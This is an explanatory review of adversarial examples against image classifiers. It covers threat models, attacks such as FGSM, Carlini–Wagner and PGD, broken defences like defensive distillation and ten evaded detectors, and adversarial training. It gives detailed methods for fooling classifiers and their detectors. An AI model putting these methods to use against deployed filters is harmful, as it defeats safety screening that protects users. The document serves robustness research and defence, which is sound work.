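# Adversarial examples and adversarial training: how the robustness of image classifiers is claimed, tested and broken

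## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed, within stated limits, so that a classifier that had labelled it correctly now mislabels it. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. In the best-known case, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda made a classifier label it a gibbon. Computer scientists found in 2013 that deep neural networks, the programs behind nearly all modern image recognition, have this weakness, and they have been trying to remove it since. The defence that has lasted best is adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on adversarial examples computed against its current weights. Many other defences looked strong when they were published, but better attacks later broke them, so much of the research concerns how to test a defence.

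People study adversarial examples for different reasons. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, begin with security, where an attacker may want a filter for indecent images to pass a picture it should block. They find the popular example of doctored road signs less convincing, since few attackers would profit much from confusing a self-driving car. Other researchers have no attacker in mind and want to know how a system behaves in the worst case, or why a machine that matches people on ordinary pictures does so much worse than they do on slightly altered ones.

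### Classifiers, logits and gradients

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so an image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs commonly divide by 255 to give a number from 0 to 1. An image classifier is a function that takes this list and produces a score for each possible class. In a neural network, the function consists of many layers of multiplications and simple non-linear steps, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights.

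The scores are called logits, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.2 for dog and −1.0 for frog. The probabilities are then about 67%, 30% and 3%, and the answer is cat.

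Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class. For the picture above, it is 0.40 if the animal is a cat and 1.20 if it is a dog. The training program computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. These numbers form the gradient with respect to the weights, and the program uses them to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

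Attackers use the same calculation, but they hold the weights fixed and let the image vary. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For the small colour picture, the gradient consists of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises. An attacker who moves the pixel values along this gradient makes the classifier more wrong, without needing to understand what the network has learned.

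### Threat models

A claim that a classifier is robust is incomplete without a threat model, which specifies what the classifier is robust against. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without one, either no experiment can refute the claim or any experiment can, because an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

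An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one.

The attacker's capability is a limit on the perturbation, the list of changes δ that the attacker adds to the image x. Two ways of measuring its size dominate the literature. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of all the changes together: square each one, add them up and take the square root. The budget ε is the largest size allowed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, write the permitted set as

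{ δ : x + δ ∈ [0, 1], ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε },

where p is ∞ or 2 and the first condition keeps the result a valid image. Mathematicians call the images within distance ε of x a ball around x. For an image of only two pixel values, the L2 ball would be a disc and the L∞ ball a square.

The ball is kept small so that no change inside it alters what the picture shows, and the correct answer stays the same. This is a poor model of real attackers, who can exceed the limit by rotating the image or putting a sticker on the object. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited" but defend it because it gives a well-defined problem and because a classifier that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions. A classifier that is robust inside the ball may still fail under those conditions.

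The remaining part is what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the weights and any defence around the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker either sees only the model's outputs, which may be the full probabilities or just the predicted class, or develops the attack on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target. Evaluators normally assume the white-box case, following the principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for cryptography in 1883 that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Robustness against a white-box attacker also implies robustness against a black-box attacker with the same budget, whereas a defence that stops only black-box attacks may depend entirely on secrecy.

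### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right, measured by running the classifier once on each image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that the classifier gets right under *all* permitted perturbations. There are too many perturbations to try them all. Computing robust accuracy exactly for L∞ and L2 balls is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which means that no known method does it in reasonable time as the problem grows.

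Researchers estimate robustness by attacking each image and measuring the share that the classifier still gets right. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, since anyone can check that the altered image is within the budget and misclassified. A failed attack is inconclusive, because the search may have missed an adversarial example within the budget. The measured share therefore includes every truly robust image plus an unknown number that a better attack would have broken, so it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

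Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, a clean accuracy of 90%. If one attack makes it mislabel 300 of those 900, its measured robust accuracy is 60%. A second, weaker attack succeeds on only 250, but 100 of them are images on which the first attack failed. An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under both attacks, so robust accuracy falls to 50%. Adding more attacks can lower this figure but cannot raise it.

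Early work already showed how loose the bound can be. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues added strong random noise to pictures of handwritten digits, and 51% were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes far smaller than the noise reduced accuracy to 0%. A tester who tried only noise would have reported that half the images were safe, although none were. Carlini and colleagues make the same point with a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. They call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

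Proofs bound the true figure from the other side. For some classifiers it is possible to prove, image by image, that no perturbation within the budget changes the correct answer, and the share of images with such a proof is the certified accuracy. On the same test images and with the same budget,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy.

Croce and colleagues rank classifiers by the upper bound because the certified figure is often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for networks that were not trained to be certified. Every number in such a ranking is therefore provisional, since a stronger attack could lower it.

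### The usual datasets, budgets and networks

Most experiments use one of four collections of images. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in grey, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 inputs. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs with 3,072 inputs each, in ten classes such as frogs and airplanes. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes. ImageNet has much larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes, so attacking and defending its classifiers takes more computation.

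Certain budgets have become conventional. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Croce and colleagues use an L∞ budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to eight of its 255 steps, or 3.1% of the range. Their L2 budget for the same datasets is 0.5, and their L∞ budget for ImageNet is 4/255. These sizes reflect a judgement that no change within them should alter an image's true label. A classifier that is robust at 8/255 may still fail completely at a somewhat larger budget. Robust accuracy is meaningful only when reported with the dataset, norm and budget used to measure it.

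Wide residual networks recur in the results. Sergey Zagoruyko and Nikos Komodakis introduced them in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016) as a version of the residual network, or ResNet, a standard design for image recognition, with more units in each layer. In the name WRN-28-10, or WideResNet-28-10, the first number is the number of convolutional layers and the second is how many times wider they are than in the original design. This network has about 36.5 million weights, according to *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (2019). The far larger WideResNet-70-16 and WideResNet-106-16 appeared at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2021.

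### The discovery in 2013

The first gradient attacks on neural networks came out of computer security, where spammers had been disguising their messages from filters for years. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) described such an attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that they later put online. The classifier they considered gives each sample a score and flags it as malicious if the score is zero or higher. The attacker starts from a malicious sample and lowers its score by gradient descent in small steps. If a step takes the sample beyond the permitted distance from the original, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. The attacker keeps going after the sample crosses the boundary between the classes, because the defender could catch a sample just past it by shifting the threshold slightly.

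Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the method on MNIST by altering an image of a "3" so that a linear support vector machine, a classifier that draws a straight boundary between two classes, classified it as a "7". They allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, about as much as turning twenty pixels from black to white. The classification changed when the image still looked only slightly like a 7.

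Biggio and colleagues ran their serious test on malicious PDF files, which the classifiers recognised by counting keywords. An attacker cannot easily delete keywords without corrupting the file but can add them freely. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get past the linear classifier almost every time. When they instead trained a surrogate on 100 samples labelled by the target classifier and attacked the surrogate, they did only slightly worse than with full knowledge of the target.

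The neural networks in the same experiment seemed much harder to evade because their score hardly changed over large regions. The gradient there was close to zero, so the descent stopped after a few steps for most samples. When Biggio and colleagues added a second term that pulled each sample towards the regions where legitimate files lie, the search could continue and evasion became far more frequent, even though the networks were no weaker than before. Anyone who had compared the classifiers using only the first attack would have picked the neural network as the secure one without good reason. Several later defences gained their reputation through the same mistake.

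Szegedy and colleagues came to the subject through deep networks for vision, and it was they who named the altered images adversarial examples. They looked for the image x′ closest to the original x that the network would assign to a chosen wrong class l. In that form the problem is very hard to solve. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), give the easier problem that Szegedy and colleagues solved in its place:

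minimise c · ‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′, l), with every pixel value of x′ between 0 and 1.

The first term keeps the new image close to the old one, and the second falls as the network assigns a higher probability to the wrong class. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too large, the image barely changes and the network still classifies it correctly, while a value that is too small gives a successful attack that changes the image more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues searched over values of c to find the nearest adversarial example. For each value, they solved the minimisation with L-BFGS, a general optimisation method that uses gradients from earlier steps to estimate how the function curves.

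The method found adversarial examples reliably, and on ImageNet people could not tell the altered images from the originals. But it was slow, because it ran a separate iterative optimisation for each image. Researchers were most puzzled that the examples transferred. An image computed to fool one network often fooled another with a different architecture, and even one trained on entirely different images of the same kind.

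### The argument from linearity

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Researchers had earlier attributed them to the networks' extreme non-linearity, perhaps together with overfitting, the tendency of a large model to memorise chance patterns in its training data.

Their argument starts from a model with no layers at all, in which a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of each weight times the change to its input. If no input may move by more than ε, the attacker does best to move every input by exactly ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each input then contributes ε times the absolute value of its weight. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the score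 changes by

ε · m · n.

The L∞ size of the perturbation is still ε however many inputs there are, while the effect grows in proportion to their number.

With CIFAR's 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and the usual budget of 8/255, the score changes by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, although no input moves by more than 3.1% of its range. The earlier picture had a logit of 2.0 for cat and 1.2 for dog. If the score is the dog logit minus the cat logit, which is also a weighted sum in a linear classifier, it rises from −0.8 to +0.16, and the prediction changes from cat to dog. Inputs already at 0 or 1 cannot always move in the direction the attacker wants, which reduces the effect somewhat. On MNIST's 784 inputs, the same weights and budget would shift the score by only 0.25.

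The arithmetic also explains why random noise is a weak attack. If each input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel. With all weights at 0.01 in absolute value, the typical shift is about 0.017, roughly 1/55 of what an attacker gets by choosing the sign of each 8/255 change.

The same perturbation has an L2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the usual L2 limit of 0.5. But an L2 attacker can change a single pixel value by the full 0.5, about sixteen times the L∞ limit. Neither limit allows every perturbation that the other does, so robust accuracies from the two settings are not comparable.

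To carry the idea over to real networks, Goodfellow and colleagues treated the loss as if it were linear in the neighbourhood of the image. The gradient with respect to the input then takes the place of the weights, and the best perturbation is

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)),

where y is the correct class and the sign function keeps only the direction of each entry. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It takes one gradient computation and one step, which made it cheap enough for researchers to train networks on adversarial examples as well as test them.

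FGSM was crude but very effective. Goodfellow and colleagues altered the panda, an ImageNet picture, with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image. On MNIST they used a far larger ε of 0.25, arguing that each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper and that people still read the digits easily. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A maxout network, a deeper type that was among the best of its day, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. For a linear model that separates only 3s from 7s, FGSM finds the exact worst case rather than an approximation, and it raised the error from 1.6% to 99%.

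The argument is correct for linear models. For deep networks, the success of FGSM is only indirect evidence, because an attack that assumes linearity can work even where the assumption is false, as long as the step reaches an image the network misclassifies. Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur tested the assumption in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). Many modern networks are made of linear pieces joined at edges, and if the linear explanation were right, an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur found them on different pieces, and found more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The way many small changes add up to a large one is still a good reason to expect adversarial examples in high dimensions. But it doesn't fully explain them in deep networks, and researchers have since proposed other explanations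 based on the training data and the features that networks learn from it.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

Linearity offered the first explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the wrong answers persist across a wide range of ε along the FGSM direction, so a perturbation only has to point roughly the right way and be large enough. If adversarial examples sat in tiny isolated pockets instead, two networks would rarely share them. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, and so are vulnerable in similar directions.

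They tested this with examples computed on the maxout network. When a linear classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near certain stored points and so behaves much less linearly, the figure was 54.3%. The difference fits the conjecture, though Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the conjecture doesn't explain all the shared mistakes. Combining models did not help much. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of the images when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted only one member.

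Adversarial perturbations can transfer between images as well as between models. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) that adding one fixed, nearly invisible pattern to natural images makes a network misclassify most of them, and that the pattern works on other networks too.

An attacker without access to a model can often use a substitute to craft adversarial examples that fool it. Transferred examples can mislead an evaluator, however, because their success depends on the pair of models. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer readily from one robust network to another, and from ordinary networks to ordinary or robust ones, but poorly from robust networks to ordinary ones. An ordinary network may therefore withstand examples made on a robust one and still have a robust accuracy close to zero, which a direct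 white-box attack would reveal.

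## Early defences and the attacks that broke them, 2015–2017

### Defensive distillation

Most early defences against adversarial examples failed or helped only slightly, but defensive distillation seemed to be the exception. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) adapted it from a method for compressing networks, in which a small network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size, because its aim is robustness rather than compression.

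The method depends on the temperature T, a number by which the softmax divides every logit before computing the probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. At T = 100, the earlier logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.2 for dog and −1.0 for frog give probabilities of about 34%, 33% and 33%. The defender trains a network at a high temperature and uses it to relabel the training images with probabilities for every class. The defender then trains a new network of the same design on these labels at the same temperature, keeps only this distilled network, and runs it at T = 1.

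A badly written 7 might get a label of 60% for 7 and 40% for 1, showing that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues expected a network trained on such labels to fit its training images less tightly, so that small changes to those images would change its output less. They also calculated that, for fixed logits, the gradients of the probabilities shrink as the temperature rises. They thought the network would keep this low sensitivity when the temperature went back to 1, but said this needed more formal analysis.

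They tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which some of them had helped to design. JSMA uses gradients to find the pixels that matter most for a chosen wrong class and pushes them to an extreme value, a few at a time. The attacker could change up to 112 input values, a seventh of an MNIST image. They ran 900 attacks per network, trying all nine wrong classes for each of 100 images. Distillation at a temperature of 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

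This was a careful test for its time. The attacker had full access to the network and used JSMA, which almost always succeeded on undistilled networks. The gradients also seemed to confirm the theory. On CIFAR-10, their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images with the distilled network, compared with 8 images with the undistilled one. Papernot and colleagues warned that L-BFGS or FGSM might still succeed. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then tested FGSM, which changes every pixel a little, whereas JSMA changes a few pixels a lot. Distillation also worked against this attack, reducing its success rate on MNIST from 88.03% to below 1.5% at an ε of 0.3.

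Papernot and colleagues wrongly assumed that an attacker would gain nothing from knowing about the defence. They reasoned that the existing attacks were "designed to be approximately optimal regardless of the targeted model", and saw no clear way to adapt them.

### Why the gradients vanished

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a way to break defensive distillation in the same month as the FGSM test. During training, the softmax divides the logits by a temperature of 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. They stay that large when the temperature is set back to 1 after training. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

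In the example, the logits would become 200 for cat, 120 for dog and −100 for frog. The probability of dog is then about e⁻⁸⁰, or 2 × 10⁻³⁵, and the computer rounds the probability of cat to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 for the correct class. All three gradients are therefore zero or nearly zero, and so is the gradient with respect to the image, which the computer calculates from them. If the gap between the top two logits is a little larger, 32-bit arithmetic rounds all the gradients to zero. L-BFGS then has no direction to follow, and FGSM takes the sign of zero and adds nothing to the image.

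Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is largest. If distillation only scaled the logits this way, every adversarial example that fooled the ordinary network would also fool the distilled one. The distilled network's gradients were tiny because its softmax was saturated, but Papernot and colleagues had interpreted them as evidence of smoothness.

Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature again inside the attack, which restored usable gradients. After also making two smaller changes to JSMA, they succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing about 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an undistilled network, but they had tuned it for distilled ones, so the comparison does not show that distillation weakened the network. FGSM still failed after they divided the logits, and they could not explain why.

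### The Carlini and Wagner attack

A month later they published a stronger attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It looks for the smallest perturbation that makes a network choose a target class t. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they add a distance to a loss, but they put the constant c on the loss:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′),

where f is their new loss.

Every pixel value has to stay between 0 and 1. An attacker could cut off any excess after each step, but this interferes with optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps. Carlini and Wagner used a change of variable instead. They wrote each pixel value as

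x′ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

and searched over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any value of w gives a valid pixel, and a standard optimiser can search without restrictions.

The loss compares the target's logit, written Z(x′)ₜ, with the largest of the other logits:

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Suppose the picture is a cat, the target is dog and κ is 0. The loss starts at 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 and falls to 0 when the dog logit catches up with the cat logit. It then stays at 0, and, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out, the search only has to reduce the distance. Cross-entropy would keep falling as confidence in the wrong answer rose. An attacker who wants that confidence can set κ above 0, so that the loss keeps falling until the dog logit leads by κ.

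Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after comparing seven candidates on undefended networks. With random target classes on MNIST, it succeeded on every image. The same formula with probabilities instead of logits succeeded on 44% of images. That fell to 18% when they counted the hardest target for each image. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but its perturbations were about a quarter larger. An evaluator who used the probability version would have concluded that an undefended network resisted more than half of the attacks.

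The difference comes from the constant c. For a loss based on probabilities, they measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large by the end, which makes the search overshoot. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so one value of c can work throughout.

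The attacker still has to find that value. In a trial on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to look for the smallest c that works, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. When comparing the losses, they ran 20 rounds of the search, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. They also rounded the resulting images to whole pixel values and counted only the attacks that still worked.

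This procedure minimises the L2 norm, and Carlini and Wagner adapted it to two other norms. The L0 norm, which Papernot and colleagues had used, counts how many pixels change, regardless of the size of each change. It has no useful gradient, so the attacker runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least, resets it to its original value and freezes it there. The attacker repeats this until the L2 attack fails on the remaining pixels. The L∞ norm has a gradient only for the largest change, so a search that reduces one change lets another grow in its place. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalised every change above a threshold, which they lowered by a tenth each time all the changes fell below it.

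All three attacks succeeded on every image against networks distilled at a temperature of 100, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation made the attacker's task somewhat harder, raising the average L2 perturbation for a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But raising the temperature did not help. Across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and perturbation size was −0.05.

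Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients, by making high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and testing them on a distilled one. With the attack's confidence parameter, κ, set to 40, nearly all of the examples transferred. Transfer between two ordinary networks needed a κ of only about 20, so distillation made transfer harder, but hiding gradients cannot stop an attacker who can get them from another network.

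Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted both findings and attributed the first to gradient masking, which researchers later studied more generally as obfuscated gradients. Their revised defence kept the temperature at 1 and added an outlier class for inputs on which the first network was uncertain. This time they ran an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's and tested whether adversarial examples transferred from defended and undefended networks. The optimisation attack still succeeded for some values of κ. They tested only on MNIST and called their evaluation preliminary.

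### Ten detectors

By 2017 several groups were trying to detect and reject adversarial examples, because nobody had managed to classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They had to rebuild seven of the detectors because the designers had not released their code, and they found one detector very hard to train, so their versions may not always have matched the originals.

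"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) considers three attackers. A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its weights, and tries to fool both the classifier and the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detection method but not the weights or the exact training data, and so crafts adversarial examples on a substitute model and relies on them transferring to the target.

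The designers got good results against attacks that ignored the detector, often FGSM or JSMA, and Carlini and Wagner could reproduce several of these results. A detector by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues, which uses the outputs of a network's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples from such attacks on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner also tested this detector against their own attack, without trying to evade detection. The best version they could train caught 81% of the adversarial examples and wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary images.

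This was one of three detectors that used a neural network to recognise adversarial images. The other two caught about 98% of the zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST. To attack a detector separate from the classifier, with full knowledge of both, Carlini and Wagner merged the two into one function with an eleventh class, "adversarial", which gets the highest score whenever the detector flags the image. They ran their usual attack on the merged function, aiming for one of the ten ordinary classes. The attack always worked against the detector by Zhitao Gong and colleagues, and the average L2 perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

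Three more detectors used principal component analysis, which describes images as components ordered by how much they vary across the data. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had noticed that adversarial images had unusual weight on the last components. This is true on MNIST, but only because the pixels at the edge of its images are nearly always 0 and attacks change them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues had their classifier use only the first components, which made it up to three times harder to fool than the same network using all of them, but still easier to fool than almost any undefended convolutional network.

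Two detectors relied on statistical tests. One compared sets of images and could not tell adversarial images from natural ones on CIFAR-10, even with sets of 10,000. The other, by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, measured how closely an image's internal representation resembled those of training images in the same class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples were more typical by this measure than the original images. The detector did better on MNIST, where evading it took an average perturbation of 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice.

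The last two detectors altered the input or the network and checked how the output changed. Blurring the image removed 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples. But a blur is equivalent to an extra network layer, and an attacker who accounted for it when computing the perturbation needed no larger a perturbation than before.

Feinman and colleagues' second detector was the hardest to beat. It runs the network repeatedly with dropout, which switches off random units, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. It caught 75% of zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier as before, it still caught 60% of attacks. These attacks were made with full knowledge of the detector, so Carlini and Wagner could have stopped there and reported a partly successful defence.

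Instead, Carlini and Wagner examined why the attack had failed, as they had urged designers to do after breaking distillation. The detector computed its score from probabilities, so again no value of c suited the whole search. They replaced the merged function with their logit loss, summed over many copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off. An image that fools all the copies will probably fool whichever one the detector draws next. The attacker knew about the detector in both attempts, and only the loss changed. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. It needed an average perturbation of 3.68 on MNIST, close to the point where people can see it, and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, about five times the usual size but still invisible. They judged this the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken".

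## How adversarial training works, 2014 onwards

### Training on one-step examples

Adversarial training is meant to remove a classifier's mistakes by training the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Defensive distillation and most of the ten detectors left the mistakes in place and were meant to make them harder to find or exploit. Szegedy and colleagues had tried a version of adversarial training in 2013, but generating the examples with L-BFGS took too much computation for extensive experiments.

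FGSM made them cheap. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a loss that gives clean and adversarial images equal weight:

½ · loss(x, y) + ½ · loss(x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)), y).

On MNIST, adversarial training cut a maxout network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also lowered a larger network's average error on clean images from 1.14% to 0.78%. A network trained instead on images with every pixel value randomly moved up or down by ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images.

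Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet with Inception v3, a standard network for that dataset. Their main version used a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy under this attack rose from 27.2% to 74.5%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

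The gain disappeared when the attacker took several small steps instead of one large one. Under an iterative attack towards the least likely class, the adversarially trained network had 3.0% accuracy and an ordinary network had 1.8%. Under an iterative version of FGSM, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with 23.5% accuracy against 26.4%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation and did not make the network robust. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

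Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained on plain FGSM examples classified 88.7% of FGSM images correctly, but only 76.6% of clean images. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation and always changes the image in the same simple way, so a network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared when the attack took several steps or did not use the correct label.

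*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even without the correct labels, which suggests a further cause. After one-step training, the gradients at the clean and perturbed images can point in slightly opposite directions, so a full step along the clean image's gradient can lower the loss rather than raise it. Under both explanations, the network has learned to defeat one attack, and its accuracy under that attack is not evidence of robustness.

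Networks trained on FGSM examples resisted white-box FGSM attacks better than they resisted examples transferred from other networks, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so this points to gradient masking. Florian Tramèr and colleagues addressed this in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) by adding examples computed on other, already trained networks. The network in training cannot weaken those examples by distorting its own gradients. On ImageNet, this improved robustness to transferred examples, but the networks remained vulnerable to white-box attacks.

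### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began with the guarantee they wanted and then looked for an attack strong enough to train against. They wrote the goal as two nested problems:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging perturbation for fixed weights. The outer minimisation is the trainer's problem of finding weights for which even that perturbation does little harm. Statisticians had studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

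If the maximum cross-entropy loss found by the inner maximisation is truly the highest possible for an image and is below 0.69, the correct class keeps a probability above 50% under every permitted perturbation, so no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. But an attack that does not reach the maximum underestimates it, and training then minimises that underestimate. FGSM often misses the maximum because it treats the loss as linear all the way to the edge of the budget.

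Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, or PGD, for the inner problem. Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss. For an L∞ budget ε, training works as follows:

```
for each batch of images x with correct classes y:
    δ ← a random number between −ε and ε for every pixel value
    repeat K times:
        g ← gradient of loss(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the image
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
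        δ ← δ with every entry cut off at −ε and ε
        δ ← (x + δ with every entry cut off at 0 and 1) − x
    h ← gradient of loss(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
    θ ← θ − η · h
```

Here α is the size of an attack step, K is the number of steps and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. The two cut-offs are the projection that gives the method its name. Kurakin and colleagues had attacked classifiers with nearly the same loop, but started it from the clean image.

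If a pixel has a value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, the attacker may move it anywhere from 92 to 108. If the search starts at 100 and the gradient is positive each time, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection brings it back to 108. It stays there until the gradient becomes negative, and the next step then lowers it to 106.

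FGSM would have moved the value to 108, using only the gradient at the clean image. PGD recomputes the gradient each time the pixel values move, so it can reverse a change that no longer helps. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel value by at most 14 units. The permitted range is 16 units wide, so a value that starts at 92 can reach 106 but not 108.

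### What random starts reveal

Gradient steps can lead to a local maximum, a perturbation with a higher loss than its neighbours but not the highest in the ball. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, yet their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers.

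They conjectured that attacks relying only on gradients would not find perturbations with much higher loss than those PGD finds, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated perturbations with much higher loss might still exist.

Restarts still made a difference in testing. On MNIST, their trained network had 93.2% accuracy against one run of a 40-step attack and 90.4% against twenty. During training, they used one random start per image in each pass through the dataset, since the next pass would draw a new one.

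### Danskin's theorem and its gap

The last two lines of the pseudocode treat the perturbation as fixed, although the most damaging perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which this is correct. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss that any permitted perturbation achieves on an image, and suppose that a single perturbation δ* achieves it. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights exists and changes continuously, then

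∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ loss(θ, x + δ*, y).

A small change in the weights may slightly shift the worst perturbation, δ*, but that shift has a negligible effect on the highest loss. The trainer can therefore find δ*, hold it fixed and update the weights as in ordinary training.

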